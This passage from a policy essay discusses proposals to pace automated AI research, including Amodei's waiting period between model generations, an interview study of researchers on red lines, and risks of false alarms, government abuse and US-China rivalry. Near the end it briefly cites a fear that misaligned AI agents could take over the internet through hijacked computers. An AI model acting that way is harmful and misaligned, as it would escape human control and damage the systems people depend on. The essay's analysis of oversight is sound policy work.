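Chan and colleagues want countries to tell each other about AI incidents and to develop norms for sharing early-warning indicators. Sharing indicators is riskier than sharing incident reports. If China learned that an American company's research had tripled in speed, it might negotiate, but it might also speed up its own research or threaten to attack first. Chan and colleagues therefore advise governments to clarify beforehand whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. They cite *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, on both deterrence and verifying agreements to pace AI progress.

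### A speed limit that needs no warning

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a rule that would apply whether or not anyone had detected an acceleration. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. His next steps after embedded evaluators were for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and for their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to study and correct the models' behaviour.

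The outline in the September essay did not explain how fast was too fast. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is more specific. It sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems building their successors, and a wider power to pace progress.

The speed limit Amodei proposes is a waiting period, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A company with a much more capable new model could not use it to develop further frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait and could also block the training or use of models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these thresholds to limits on computing power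 but proposes no values for them.

The growth calculation gives a rough idea of what the wait could achieve. Suppose that each doubling of software quality requires a new model, and that research stops during each wait. Eight waits would separate the nine doublings:

| Length of each wait | Added by eight waits | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17 months |
| 14 days | 4 months | 21 months |
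| 60 days | 16 months | 33 months |
| 90 days | 24 months | 41 months |

The real delay would be shorter, because the older model could continue the research during each wait. But a minimum time between generations still addresses the part of the loop that Ord identified as essential to runaway growth. The wait, like the automatic trading halts introduced after the Flash Crash, would not depend on an official recognising the danger as it happens.

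Anthropic is trying the shortest of these waits, 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is some evidence that a company can use extra time well, although the number does not show how serious the problems were. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

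A legal waiting period would still depend on monitoring, because an agency would have to know when a company finished a model and what the company did with it. A company could also split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which made a model "much more capable". The exception for safety work is another weak point, since a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably may also make them better researchers.

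In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts they have enough force. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He also writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Other critics want a ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The proposals differ most in how far they depend on a timely warning:

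| Proposal | What would start it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Evidence from indicators, at levels not yet set | Conditions on development, limits on growth, or pauses for specific research |
| Amodei's waiting period | Every much more capable model | 60 to 90 days before it may help build successors |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A model that outpaces safety work | An agency blocks its training or use |
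| RAND's strategy | A crisis or a change in the main uncertainties | Officials choose from prepared plans |
| The Casar and Sanders bill | Passage of the law | A permanent ban on superintelligent AI |

### What 25 AI researchers think of red lines

A red line is a limit that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about red lines and automated research in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

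Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, participants worried that development would outpace society's ability to understand or control it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. Some participants thought company staff had seen the pace of progress firsthand, while others pointed out that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate.

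The researchers were divided over red lines, and even supporters saw problems. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an explosion. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that a limit would come too early and block useful work, or too late to achieve anything. A trigger based on the speed of research has the same weaknesses, but it can do less damage if at first it only requires more frequent reports.

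According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, but the detailed results are less clear. Five people clearly preferred transparency to rigid limits, often without being asked directly. They suggested compulsory reports on automation, more information about internal models and continued human oversight. One argued that any limit fixed today would look silly in hindsight.

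Of the 20 participants who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep their best AI systems for research to themselves, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. The figure in the abstract is higher, with 17 of all 25 participants expecting systems with advanced coding or research skills to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. That count may include some who gave conditional answers. Participants who expected secrecy most often cited competitive advantage, followed by the shortage of compute. Those who expected release cited the companies' need for revenue.

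These numbers apply to the participants, not to AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, which may have favoured people already interested in the subject. One author developed the categories alone, and an AI system sorted many of the answers into them. The interviews took place before the rapid automation and security incidents of 2026, so opinions on red lines may have changed since.

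### False alarms and delayed benefits

Any trigger sensitive enough to give months of warning will sometimes go off for the wrong reason, such as a human breakthrough or a change in the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. But they call reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal, so their argument is mainly a reason for governments to choose their response carefully rather than to avoid collecting the evidence.

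The harm done by a false alarm depends greatly on the response. Unnecessary monthly reports waste some staff time, while an unnecessary permanent ban could set progress back by decades. A short pause falls in between, and Anthropic's six-week delay gives a small indication of how much harm one does. The company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei discussed the delay, so investors did not seem to regard it as a disaster. However, share prices move for many reasons, and a delay imposed by a government might worry investors more than one the company chose.

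Slower progress would also harm patients. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long general pause would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. The waiting period would lead to fewer, because it restricts only the use of a model to build its successors, and medical researchers could use the model in the meantime.

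### Who would control the brakes

A government could abuse the power to pause research. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. An official could declare an emergency at one company while ignoring the same figures at another, and outsiders would struggle to detect this because the reports would be confidential. Triggers that apply the same formula to every company would leave less room for such abuse, as would requiring officials to explain each decision to a court or legislative committee with access to the confidential figures.

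Companies could also benefit from rules they helped to design. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's earlier call for a coordinated pause, in June, came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares.

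The conflict of interest is real, but whether a slowdown helps the leading company depends on the rule. Freezing every company's research would preserve its lead, while a capability threshold would stop the leading company first and give the others time to catch up. This is a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose the thresholds, as Amodei himself proposes.

### Rivals who do not slow down

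No company or country wants to slow down alone. In June, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced companies in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, described this as an extremely complex process of AI arms control.

Even the American companies might not cooperate. Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said that Elon Musk "would never slow down". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed Amodei's call in September but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might protect people from misuse of a new model, but it would not slow the feedback loop.

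A common rule could stop American companies from overtaking each other, but it would not bind Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, it would use up 40 to 75 per cent of the four-to-seven-month lead over Chinese open-weight models that AISI measured in cybersecurity. Chinese companies might gain less if they learn much of what they know from American models.

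Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, so he sees China as even less of a reason to reject a slowdown. But these restrictions could make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". The state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

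The most practical step so far is a channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. The two countries agreed on it in September, and Amodei welcomed it. It could help if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other. But like the incident laws, it does not require anyone to warn that research is accelerating.

### Whether Washington would act

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. He replied to Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto, and later that month vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). Clark, who co-wrote the September paper and is therefore arguing for his own side, describes current American strategy as mostly acceleration and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing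 on its brakes.

A clear warning might change the president's mind, and some preparations already fit his aims. A government that wants to win the race has good reason to know how fast each company is moving and to plan for an attack by runaway agents. It has less reason to accept a waiting period, which is meant to slow American companies down.

According to *Anthropic* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes legislation more likely to get a hearing. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the danger could arise between March and September 2027, so even a law passed unusually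 quickly might come too late. In the meantime, Anthropic's 14-day wait is self-imposed, and the company can lengthen, shorten or drop it.
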